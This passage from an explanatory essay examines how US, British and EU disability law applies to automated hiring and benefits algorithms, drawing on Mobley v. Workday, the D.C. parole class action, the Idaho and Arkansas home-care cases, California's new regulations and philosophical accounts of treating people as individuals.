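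The EEOC presented its guidance as an application of existing principles, and the guidance never had the force of law. The agency removed it from its website in January 2025. The Department of Justice's shorter guidance on the same subject, also non-binding, was still online in July 2026. Removing the EEOC's document did not change the statute, the regulations or the court decisions, so an applicant can make the same arguments without citing it. But employers and applicants lost an official explanation of how the rules apply to software, and a judge has less reason to give weight to a document the agency has taken down.

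### Relief for everyone in a system

A case about parole in Washington, D.C., shows how a court can handle many disabled people's different needs in one lawsuit, even though the law protects each person separately. The U.S. Parole Commission supervises people there after prison, together with a second federal agency, the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency. People under supervision have to attend frequent appointments and can be sent back to prison for missing them, even if they have committed no new crime.

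The ACLU of D.C., which helped bring the case in 2024, describes the case's two original plaintiffs. William Mathis was a 70-year-old veteran with congestive heart failure. The agencies punished him, at one point by incarcerating him, for missing appointments on days when he was receiving hospital treatment, and then released him on the same conditions. Kennedy Davis had chronic pain and limited mobility from severe burns, and also had anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The agencies had him arrested after he went less than two weeks without contacting his supervision officer, although he had attended every drug test and tested negative each time.

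In September 2024, at an early stage of the case, Judge Trevor McFadden rejected the agencies' defence that other factors had also contributed to the violations. The two men had a claim under Section 504 once their disabilities made it harder for them than for nondisabled people to take part in supervision, and they did not need to prove that disability was the only cause of their later imprisonment. *Mathis v. US Parole Commission PI Order* (2024) required the agencies to assess what accommodations each man needed, based on his "individual disability-related needs", and to provide them.

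The reasoning in the parole decision could help job applicants who never got a fair chance to take a test. Someone who could not use an interview platform may be unable to prove that she would have gotten the job, but she can show that the platform made it harder for her to compete. Still, courts hearing employment cases don't have to follow the decision, because it concerned a government program and a temporary order. A screen-out claim in particular requires a lost opportunity.

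The order helped only Mathis and Davis. In February 2025, McFadden certified a class of everyone with a disability who is or will be under the agencies' supervision in the District and needs accommodation to have an equal opportunity to succeed. *Mathis v. United States Parole Commission* (Bialek, O'Hara and London, 2024) identifies it as a class under Rule 23(b)(2), the federal rule for cases where one order can give the whole class relief. Mathis had died before the certification, and Davis continued as the named plaintiff.

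Members of the class need different things. A man with heart failure may need fewer trips across the city, while someone with an intellectual disability may need an officer to explain the conditions in simple language. But the plaintiffs say they all face agencies that have no system for finding out what anyone needs. A court can order the agencies to create one without deciding thousands of accommodations itself. In February 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to find the agencies liable without a trial, and the agencies asked for judgment in their own favour.

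Group statistics serve as supporting evidence in the case. The ACLU of D.C. reports that 10 percent of all people under supervision faced proceedings solely for technical violations in 2021 or 2022, compared with 18 percent of those the supervision agency classified as having a mental disability. The difference suggests a widespread problem but does not by itself show that missing accommodations caused it. It also does not measure outcomes for people who have only physical disabilities, such as Mathis.

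Other systems contain one barrier that affects a whole class in much the same way. Maccarone describes one in *Federal Court Rules California Vote-by-Mail Program Discriminates Against Class of Voters* (2026), from the nonprofit Disability Rights Advocates. The court ruled that the program violated the ADA, Section 504 and state law because it forced blind voters and others who cannot use printed ballots to rely on someone else to return their votes. The court could identify this unlawful feature without first assessing each voter.

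Hiring software can have either problem. If a test doesn't work with screen readers, an order to repair it would help every applicant who uses one. If an employer has no working procedure for accommodation requests, repairing one test wouldn't help applicants with other disabilities, and a court would need to order a procedure that responds to each person's request.

### Duties in Britain and the European Union

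Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer must make reasonable adjustments when one of its practices puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled. "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. The duty to an applicant does not apply if the employer did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, about the disability and the likely disadvantage. The duty can therefore apply even if nobody requested an adjustment. Public services and businesses that serve the public have a broader duty to anticipate what disabled people will need.

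A British case closely resembles the EEOC's examples. Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government lawyer. The first stage was an online multiple-choice test of how candidates would act in various situations. She asked to write short answers instead, but the Government Legal Service refused. She scored 12 out of 22, two points below the pass mark. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld her claims of indirect discrimination, failure to make reasonable adjustments and discrimination arising from disability. The Government Legal Service had a legitimate reason to test candidates' judgment, but it could have done so with written answers.

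The last of those claims requires no comparison with other people. It concerns unfavourable treatment because of something that results from a person's disability, such as absence for medical treatment. The employer can defend its action only as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A British applicant rejected for a gap in employment that resulted from disability could bring this claim without showing how the rule affected disabled people in general.

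British courts have also been more willing than the *Barnett* majority to set aside ordinary rules for filling jobs. In *Archibald v Fife Council* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a road sweeper who could no longer walk. It held that a reasonable adjustment could include moving her to an office job without the usual competitive interview. Her employer had no seniority system like the one at US Airways, so the two cases do not directly conflict.

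In the European Union, Directive 2000/78 requires employers to take appropriate measures, "where needed in a particular case", so that a disabled person can get a job, do it and advance in it. Employers are exempt if the measures would be a disproportionate burden, which is harder to show when public funding covers the cost. The EU's Court of Justice held in *HR Rail* (2022) that the duty can include moving a worker to another vacant job he can do. The case concerned a trainee who maintained railway tracks until he needed a pacemaker, which the electromagnetic fields on the tracks could disrupt.

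The court also decided a case much like *Bates*. In *Tartu Vangla* (2021), an Estonian prison dismissed an officer after nearly 15 years because his hearing fell below a legal minimum. The law did not allow anyone to check whether he could do the job or to test his hearing with a hearing aid, although officers could wear glasses or contact lenses for the eyesight test. The court accepted that prison safety was a legitimate aim but ruled that EU law did not permit an absolute threshold of this kind.

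## How courts and regulators have treated automated decisions

Few courts have applied disability law to hiring software. Experts cited in the Reuters report *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) say that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI and that suits over new technology are complicated. The best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023, and the court has not yet considered whether the software screened anyone out. Disputes over home care and health insurance have gone further, though mostly under laws other than disability law.

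### A hundred rejections as evidence

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting software, and that every application failed. Many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

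Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that discrimination law covered Workday or identify a specific practice that caused the harm, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley added details, and in July Lin let the central claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The ADA, Title VII and the federal age discrimination law all define "employer" to include an employer's agent, so Workday could be liable if employers had handed the work of rejecting applicants to its software, as Mobley alleged. Lin rejected his other argument, that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed his claims of intentional race and age discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

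The disparate-impact claims survived for race, age and disability, although Mobley had no statistics about other applicants. Lin accepted Mobley's own record of rejections as enough for this early stage. Employers in many industries had rejected him, and they all used Workday. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin distinguished an earlier case against Uber, in which the plaintiff had relied on a "single data point", his own dismissal.

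A rough calculation shows why 100 rejections might seem suspicious. The plaintiffs say that Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, as reported in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance of success, the probability of 100 failures would be:

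(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,700

But one person's applications are not independent. A weakness in Mobley's résumé could count against him every time, and some jobs attract far more applicants than others. The calculation also can't separate the effects of race, age, depression and an ordinary lack of fit. To show that a personality test screened him out because of depression, Mobley would need evidence about the test itself.

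Lin applied the ordinary disparate-impact standard to the disability claim, which requires a significant effect on a protected group. The ADA's screen-out provision also covers a criterion that excludes one individual. The difference has not mattered so far because the claim survived under the ordinary standard. It could matter at trial if Mobley can prove how a hiring test affected him but not how it affected other people with depression.

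### Jill Hughes's claim

In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs, including Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor who has asthma. Lin dismissed Hughes's disability claim on March 6, 2026. The complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated on the basis of physical disability, according to the trade news site HR Dive (2026). A personality test might detect depression, but the plaintiffs had not explained how software would detect asthma. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing doubted that it could detect asthma, but expected similar arguments to succeed on different facts.

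Lin allowed Hughes to try again, and the plaintiffs filed a new complaint on March 27. It alleges that Workday's tools use proxies, meaning recorded data that correlate with disability, such as interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. On this theory, the software could mark Hughes down for the traces of her treatment without detecting that she had cancer, like the chatbot that rejects people with long employment gaps.

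Workday objected that Lin had not authorised a new theory. On June 22, Lin disagreed and let the claim proceed on procedural grounds. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the new allegations fell within the permission she had given in March. In the same order, she dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because that plaintiff had never asked to add it. She did not decide whether Workday's tools use employment gaps, whether a gap affected Hughes, or whether screening people in this way violates the ADA.

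The ruling is therefore weak legal support for the idea that proxies can create liability, although HR Dive reports that Lin thought the new complaint had strengthened the claim. To win, Hughes will need evidence that an employer used a feature that evaluated her application, that something connected with her illness lowered the result, and that she could have done the job.

Workday denies the claims and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits. That answers an accusation that the software looks for disability, but it doesn't fully answer Hughes, because work history is normally part of a person's qualifications.

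### Access to the evidence

Workday also says that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data from its bias tests, but on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce it. She held that the data was covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests served to provide legal advice and not a business purpose, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Beeler also held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

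The plaintiffs also failed to get data about people who applied to Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to demand the data from those customers. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, so she encouraged the two sides to find a solution. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, including its EEO-1 reports to the government, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. EEO-1 reports count employees by sex, race and type of job, but not by disability.

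There is a good argument for keeping bias tests confidential, since a company may look harder for problems if it knows a bad result won't become evidence against it. But the ruling also lets a company advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of testing to preserve the privilege. Hughes may not have lost much. If the tests compared only racial groups and the sexes, they would not show what happens to people with gaps for medical treatment.

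### Whether disabled applicants can sue as a class

Lin has let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join his age claim. More than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring such claims, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10, and Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027.

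Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's case against a class action over three of its hiring features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features with different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

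This last argument would be stronger if it compared rates. Most applications fail at any employer, so rejection and silence in both groups are unsurprising. The plaintiffs would need to know whether otherwise similar applicants failed more often where an employer had enabled the feature. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

The disability class is probably the hardest of the four to certify. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court required members of a class to share a question that a court can answer for all of them. Mobley complains about personality tests and Hughes about signs of medical treatment, so a finding about one would not settle the other's claim. A narrower class might work, such as everyone whose score a particular feature lowered because of medical leave. The lawyers would still have to find those people, most of whom will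 have told no one why they left work.

In September 2026, the ACLU announced that the court in the Washington, D.C., parole case had ruled for the class, finding that the supervision agencies had systematically failed to consider and accommodate people with disabilities. Job applicants could seek a similar class ruling against an employer that has no working procedure for accommodation requests.

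### Complaints against Intuit, HireVue and Criteria

Some disputes begin with a complaint to a government agency, which can investigate even if no one has assembled a class of plaintiffs. In March 2025, for example, the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint for D.K. with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC about her interview at Intuit. The complaint relies on the ADA, Title VII and Colorado's discrimination law, according to *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), a press release from Public Justice, one of the groups.

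Both companies dispute her account. Intuit's records should show whether software scored the interview, and its correspondence with D.K. should show whether she asked for a human captioner and what answer she received. Until an agency or court makes findings, both her account and the companies' denials remain unproven.

In its October 2026 complaint about Criteria's Emotify, a test in which candidates match faces to emotions, the ACLU argues that the test may screen out autistic people. It also makes a different legal argument, that the test is probably a medical or psychological examination, which an employer may not give before a conditional job offer. The ACLU also raises concerns about Criteria's cognitive and personality tests and its AI tools for video interviews and for monitoring candidates. These are also allegations, since the ACLU's announcement presents only its own side.

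A claim that a test is an unlawful medical examination could be much easier to prove than a claim that it screens out disabled people. If a test is a medical examination, giving it too early in hiring is unlawful whatever the result. An applicant would not need to show that autism lowered her score or to compare pass rates.

A federal appeals court accepted an argument of this kind in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). The company had used a psychological test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to decide on promotions, and said it was measuring personality traits. The court held that the test was a medical examination because its designers intended it, at least in part, to reveal mental illness. The argument is less direct for Emotify. The ACLU says that Emotify closely mirrors diagnostic tests for autism, but that would not establish that Criteria designed it to diagnose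 anything. An agency would have to decide how much weight to give the resemblance.

### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

When a state uses an algorithm to divide care among disabled people, no one can calculate a ratio comparing disabled and non-disabled people, because everyone in the program is disabled. Two of the most important cases concern such programs, and the courts in both relied on other areas of law.

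In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged how Idaho set their budgets for home and community care under Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. The state used a formula that converted assessment answers into a dollar amount. Many budgets fell in 2011. When people asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

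In 2015, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld an order protecting people from benefit cuts because the notices they received did not explain the cuts adequately. In 2016, the trial court considered the formula itself and found that the state had built it from poor data, after discarding about two thirds of its records because of errors and gaps. The court also criticised the appeals process, in which people had no written standards to rely on and often had nobody to help them. It ruled that the formula arbitrarily deprived people of benefits and so violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

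The Arkansas case began when the state stopped letting nurses use their judgment to set hours of home care. From 2016, a nurse entered the answers to more than 280 questions, and an algorithm used about 60 factors to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. The state had probably broken its own administrative law by adopting the new method without first giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. In 2018, the trial judge struck down the rule on the same ground. Neither court decided whether the algorithm discriminated or assigned the wrong number of hours.

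The Arkansas litigation exposed an error that an average could easily have hidden. The software did not account properly for cerebral palsy, so it gave hundreds of people incorrect results, mostly too few hours of care. Lawyers discovered this by asking how the algorithm had treated particular clients, and did not need to compare groups.

Both grounds have limits. A state that loses for failing to consult the public can hold a consultation and adopt a similar algorithm. Due process protects people more strongly, since they can demand reasons and a fair chance to contest them, but the Constitution requires it only of governments. Applicants rejected by a private employer's hiring software usually have no appeal.

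### Medicare Advantage and the individual patient

Federal health regulators require private Medicare insurers to consider the individual patient when deciding whether care is medically necessary. About half of the people in Medicare, the federal health program for older people and some younger disabled people, get their coverage through these insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, adopted the rule in April 2023. Since January 2024, plans have had to consider the patient's medical history, her doctors' recommendations and her clinical notes. A doctor or other suitable health professional must review a denial before the plan issues it.

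CMS said in February 2024 that, under the rule, a plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but the algorithm has to account for the individual's circumstances. A plan cannot end someone's care based only on a prediction drawn from a larger set of patients.

Suppose a model predicts that a woman recovering from a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility, because similar patients stayed 17 days on average. She also has Parkinson's disease, and on day 17 she still cannot get out of bed safely. Her health plan is allowed to use the prediction to schedule a review, but it is not allowed to stop paying because of the prediction alone, however accurate the model is on average.

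This is close to what the Supreme Court required in *Arline*, although the rule comes from Medicare law and protects every patient, disabled or not. It also places the duty on the insurer, which must look at the patient's records before it denies coverage. A job applicant, by contrast, has to suspect that a test has misjudged her and then ask for a change.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. That figure doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate, because very few patients appeal and those with strong cases may be more likely to.

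In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, holding that Medicare law displaced them. The judge let the plaintiffs continue with claims that the insurer broke its contract, because its documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. An insurer could therefore avoid a similar claim by changing the wording of its documents.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

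On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any statute or regulation. The order cites Title VII as an example and does not mention the ADA, but its reference to "all statutes" could be read to include it. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact, though the workers who filed them could still sue on their own.

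That January, just after the president changed the government's policy on AI, the EEOC took down its guidance on software and disability, along with its separate guidance on software under Title VII. Even before the April order, the agency had not brought its own suit to challenge an employer's use of AI, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It had filed a brief supporting Mobley. Private plaintiffs were therefore already doing most of the work of testing the law on hiring software.

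On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the legal argument for the retreat in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argues that an employer who fears liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. To prevent this, the office would treat a disparate impact only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination.

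The opinion, which courts can reject, would also make the employer's defence much easier. A practice would count as a business necessity if it were rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job. A plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity.

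The constitutional argument does not transfer easily to disability. Courts are deeply suspicious of any rule that treats people differently by race, but since *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) they have generally accepted distinctions based on disability if there is a rational reason for them. An employer who offers a blind applicant a spoken test is taking her blindness into account, as the ADA requires. The ADA is largely meant to create the pressure that the Office of Legal Counsel objects to under Title VII. It also bars people from suing an employer for treating them worse because they do not have a disability.

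The two rules also have different origins. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The ADA has expressly prohibited criteria that screen out an individual with a disability since Congress passed it in 1990. A court could therefore adopt the office's theory of Title VII in full without affecting the ADA's prohibition.

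The more realistic threat comes from wording the two laws share. Both allow a practice that is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". An employer could argue that this phrase should mean the same thing in both laws, so that a test only has to be helpful. The memory game might meet that standard because it works for most applicants. The employer would still lose to the blind applicant, because a spoken test would have met the employer's need.

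The weaker standard would harm applicants more where no accommodation is obvious. An applicant with depression who challenges questions about optimism may not be able to suggest another format for them. Her strongest argument is that optimism has too little to do with the job, and an employer could defeat that argument much more easily if it had to show only that the questions were helpful.

### California's rules on automated decisions

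California's Civil Rights Council, by contrast, adopted regulations on automated decisions in employment that took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which covers employers with as few as five employees. The act also defines disability more broadly than the ADA, because a condition need only limit a major life activity, not "substantially" limit it.

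The regulations cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. A vendor therefore can't avoid them just by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. Several provisions deal with problems that have come up in the cases above:

- A proxy is a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, such as disability, and using one can be unlawful.
- Software that measures reaction time, dexterity, facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and the employer may need to offer an accommodation.
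- A game, puzzle or other automated challenge can count as a medical inquiry if it is likely to reveal a disability.
- An agent can include a company that screens applicants for an employer, even if it does so through software.
- Employers must keep the data from automated systems for four years.

The rule on games helps the ACLU's case against Emotify because it covers tests based on what they are likely to reveal, whereas under *Karraker* much depended on what the test's designers had intended. The rule on records should help people in Hughes's position find out what the software did with their applications.

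California law may also protect applicants who live in other states. In her June 2026 order, Lin let their state-law claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in screening, without a finding against the employer. The state-law claims in *Mobley* concern race, sex and age, but her reasoning does not depend on the type of discrimination alleged.

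The regulations make an employer's bias testing relevant as evidence, including its quality, recency, scope and results and how the employer responded, but they do not require testing. Because a company generally cannot rely on test results in its defence and also keep them privileged, employers have a reason to give up the secrecy that Workday won in May.

Separate rules from the state's privacy agency give people some control over automated decisions about them. Businesses that already use automated technology for important decisions, including hiring, have until January 1, 2027, to comply. They must tell people in advance that they use it, explain on request how it reached a result, and in many cases let people opt out. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions could matter here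 too.

In hiring, an employer is also exempt from offering an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Because the employer first decides whether the exemption applies, an applicant whose disability makes the tool inaccurate may have to show that it discriminates before she can insist on opting out, although she can still ask for an accommodation.

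## Whether people should be assessed as individuals, and at what cost

Judges often say that people must be treated as individuals, but the phrase has more than one meaning. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, separates two. In a thin sense, it means deciding case by case, using detailed information. A town can treat dogs as individuals in this sense by testing each one for safety instead of banning certain breeds. In the other sense, it is a kind of moral respect owed to persons. (Computer scientists use "individual fairness" for something else, a mathematical rule that similar people should get similar results.)

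The applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder who scored badly on the distraction test is a useful case for comparing accounts of individual assessment. Suppose that 30 percent of people with his condition and score do the job well in a noisy office, and 80 percent do at a quiet workstation. The employer has seen only his score.

### Every judgment generalises

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nobody can make decisions without generalising. A generalisation can be useful even if it has many exceptions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), pit bulls made up about 1 percent of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone, even though very few pit bulls killed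 anyone.

Schauer also thought that individual evidence depends on generalisations. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) quotes his remark that an apparently individualized analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". A manager impressed by a candidate's calm in an interview assumes that people who are calm in interviews usually cope well at work. Even a manager who relies on a work trial assumes that someone who does a task well once will probably do it well again.

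This is a good reply to anyone who wants employers to avoid statistics altogether, but it doesn't justify rejecting the applicant. The employer relied on the 30 percent figure when it should have used the 80 percent one. Both are generalisations, but only the second describes the conditions he would work in.

### Using all the information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, quoted in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018), proposes that you treat someone as an individual if and only if your treatment is informed by all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not. The employer fails this test if it could easily have learned that a quiet workstation would help, for example by asking all applicants whether they needed an accommodation.

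Beeghly objects that whether information is reasonably available depends on how hard it is to get. She imagines a man, raised in an isolated sect, who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks they are degenerates. He may have no reasonable access to better information, so the definition implies that he has treated them as individuals. An employer could also wrongly meet the definition by buying software that gives applicants no way to contact a person. To close this loophole, we would have to count as reasonably available any information the employer could have obtained if it had set up its hiring process sensibly.

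An employer might also learn everything about the applicant, agree that he would do well at a quiet workstation, and reject him because it doesn't want to provide one. Even though it used all the information, it could have violated the ADA.

### Respect for a person's choices

Eidelson thinks Lippert-Rasmussen's definition turns a specific moral complaint into a general demand to be careful with evidence. On his own account, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they can shape their own lives. Someone judging a person must therefore give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of the choices she has made, and must not treat her future choices as already settled. His example is an employer who rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

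Eidelson argues that decision-makers may need to consider a person's race to interpret her record correctly, because bias may have distorted it. The same reasoning applies to disability. A two-year gap in employment looks like a lack of commitment until the employer learns that the applicant was in hospital, so hiding her disability may make the employer's judgment less individual.

Eidelson's account works well if the applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder has spent years learning to manage his condition and has succeeded in a similar job. Ignoring that history would be disrespectful as well as inaccurate. The account works less well for the blind applicant, because a good memory isn't a choice, and a game can mismeasure hers without overlooking any choice she has made. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, instead criticise Eidelson on the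 grounds that locking someone up violates her autonomy without necessarily ignoring her individuality. They would look for evidence of a person's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind her actions, but a memory test doesn't measure those either.

### Whether a human has to decide

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, considers the more demanding idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this individual justice. A person can recognise that a fact matters the first time she encounters it, whereas a trained model may have no input for it. If an applicant explains that the test's audio interferes with his hearing aid, a recruiter can understand the problem even if no previous applicant has mentioned it.

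Schauer's point still applies, because the recruiter generalises too. But she can notice when a generalisation doesn't fit and look for a better one. That helps only if she has information the software lacks and the authority to change the test. A recruiter who sees only a name and a low score, and has 200 other files to review, will probably reject the same people the software would, and reviewers often defer to automated scores.

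Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that no jurisdiction has defined such a right precisely. He finds no general justification for one and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Calibration isn't enough for disabled applicants. A score of 0.3 for the applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder would be calibrated for noisy offices but would still mislead an employer who could give him a quiet office.

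### The social model of disability

The accounts so far concern how to judge a person, while the social model of disability gives a reason to change the conditions that person faces. British disabled activists developed it in the 1970s. In 1976 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation distinguished impairment, such as being unable to see, from disability, the disadvantage society adds by how it organises buildings, work and other parts of life. The older medical model locates the problem in the person's body and looks mainly to treatment.

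Under the strictest form of the social model, barriers cause all of the disadvantage that disabled people face. Critics, including many disabled people, reply that pain and fatigue can limit someone in any environment. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a middle position, in which disability results from the interaction between impairments and barriers. This position is enough to justify changing an inaccessible test, because a low score on it also results from an interaction between the person and the test.

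Adjusting the score is often cheaper, but it can't recover what the test failed to measure. Suppose Dana and Eli both have limited use of their hands and take a typed test of tax knowledge.

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Score if typing were no barrier | 80 | 60 |
| Points lost because of typing | 30 | 5 |
| Typed score | 50 | 55 |
| Typed score plus the average loss of 17.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 |

The adjustment corrects their average, but the employer still ranks Eli above Dana, who knows more. If they answered aloud, Dana would score 80 and Eli 60. Adding points works only when everyone loses about the same number of points and the employer knows that number, which is unlikely when disabilities vary so much.

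The social model doesn't settle how much an employer should spend on removing a barrier. The ADA sets the limit at undue hardship.

### Justice instead of fairness

Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that a system can treat disabled people fairly and still harm them. Drawing on the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, they say work on fairness tries to raise the position of disadvantaged people without examining the privileges of others. It also relies on clearly defined traits and tends to consider one identity at a time. Finally, it looks for injustice in particular areas, such as employment, even though the same standards may harm someone throughout her life.

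Bennett and Keyes first consider software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and behaviour. Existing diagnoses are biased by gender, race and class, so a fairness researcher might add data on the children doctors tend to miss. Bennett and Keyes argue that a more accurate tool would also give professionals more power to decide who counts as autistic, and that an early diagnosis can expose a child to harmful therapies. Their second case is software that describes the world to blind people. Developers could train it to recognise household objects from poorer countries, but it would still shift judgment from the blind user to an expensive commercial product, and its usefulness could help to justify surveillance.

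An employer can ask for medical documents when someone requests accommodation for a disability that isn't obvious, so a person who can't afford a diagnosis may not get the change she needs. Bennett and Keyes warn that reforms of this kind can mainly help disabled people who are otherwise privileged.

The paper analyses the two technologies but does not measure how they affect people. A blind person might reasonably want the software despite the risks. The argument is also more useful for deciding whether to build a system than for resolving one person's complaint. It gives a good reason to ask why an employer scores facial expressions at all, but an applicant the employer has already rejected also needs a rule she can enforce.

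### The burdens of individual assessment

The person who was wronged usually has to start the process of enforcing an individual right. She has to realise that the test has misjudged her, disclose a disability, explain what would help and, if the employer refuses, find a lawyer. The people with the least money, energy or knowledge of the law are the least likely to manage this. Disclosure also has risks, and Bennett and Keyes note that disabled people choose strategically whether and how to disclose. An employer can remove part of the burden by letting every applicant choose between typed and spoken answers without giving a reason.

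Discretion also means that two managers may respond differently to the same request, and a prejudiced one can present a refusal as a judgment about the individual. For example, officials notoriously used literacy tests, which assessed people individually, to stop Black Americans from voting. One argument for age limits on voting and driving, made in an interview published by Case Western Reserve University, is that testing everyone would be expensive and would introduce its own errors and abuses.

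A fixed formula is more consistent than a manager's judgment, but it can repeat the same error in many cases. The Arkansas home-care algorithm repeated its error about cerebral palsy for hundreds of people. Managers would be more consistent if they had written standards, had to record their reasons and knew that someone else could review a refusal.

Individual assessment also takes time. Spending 20 minutes on each of 100,000 applicants would take an employer about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. Assessing only the 2 percent who asked for it would take about 670 hours. That saving comes from the 98 percent who don't ask, including those who don't know that the test has misjudged them.

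The accommodations themselves are often cheap. In surveys by the Job Accommodation Network, a federally funded advice service, around half or more of the employers who could give a figure said an accommodation had cost nothing. When there was a one-time expense, it was typically a few hundred dollars. These employers had contacted the service for advice, so they may not represent employers generally, and the figures may leave out staff time.

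Finally, deciding cases one at a time can hide a pattern. If 50 screen-reader users each ask for another version of a test and get it, the employer has assessed all 50 properly, but it may never notice that the standard version needs fixing. Applicants who don't ask for another version will continue to fail the standard one. Group statistics can at least alert the employer to the problem.

### Did the ADA reduce employment?

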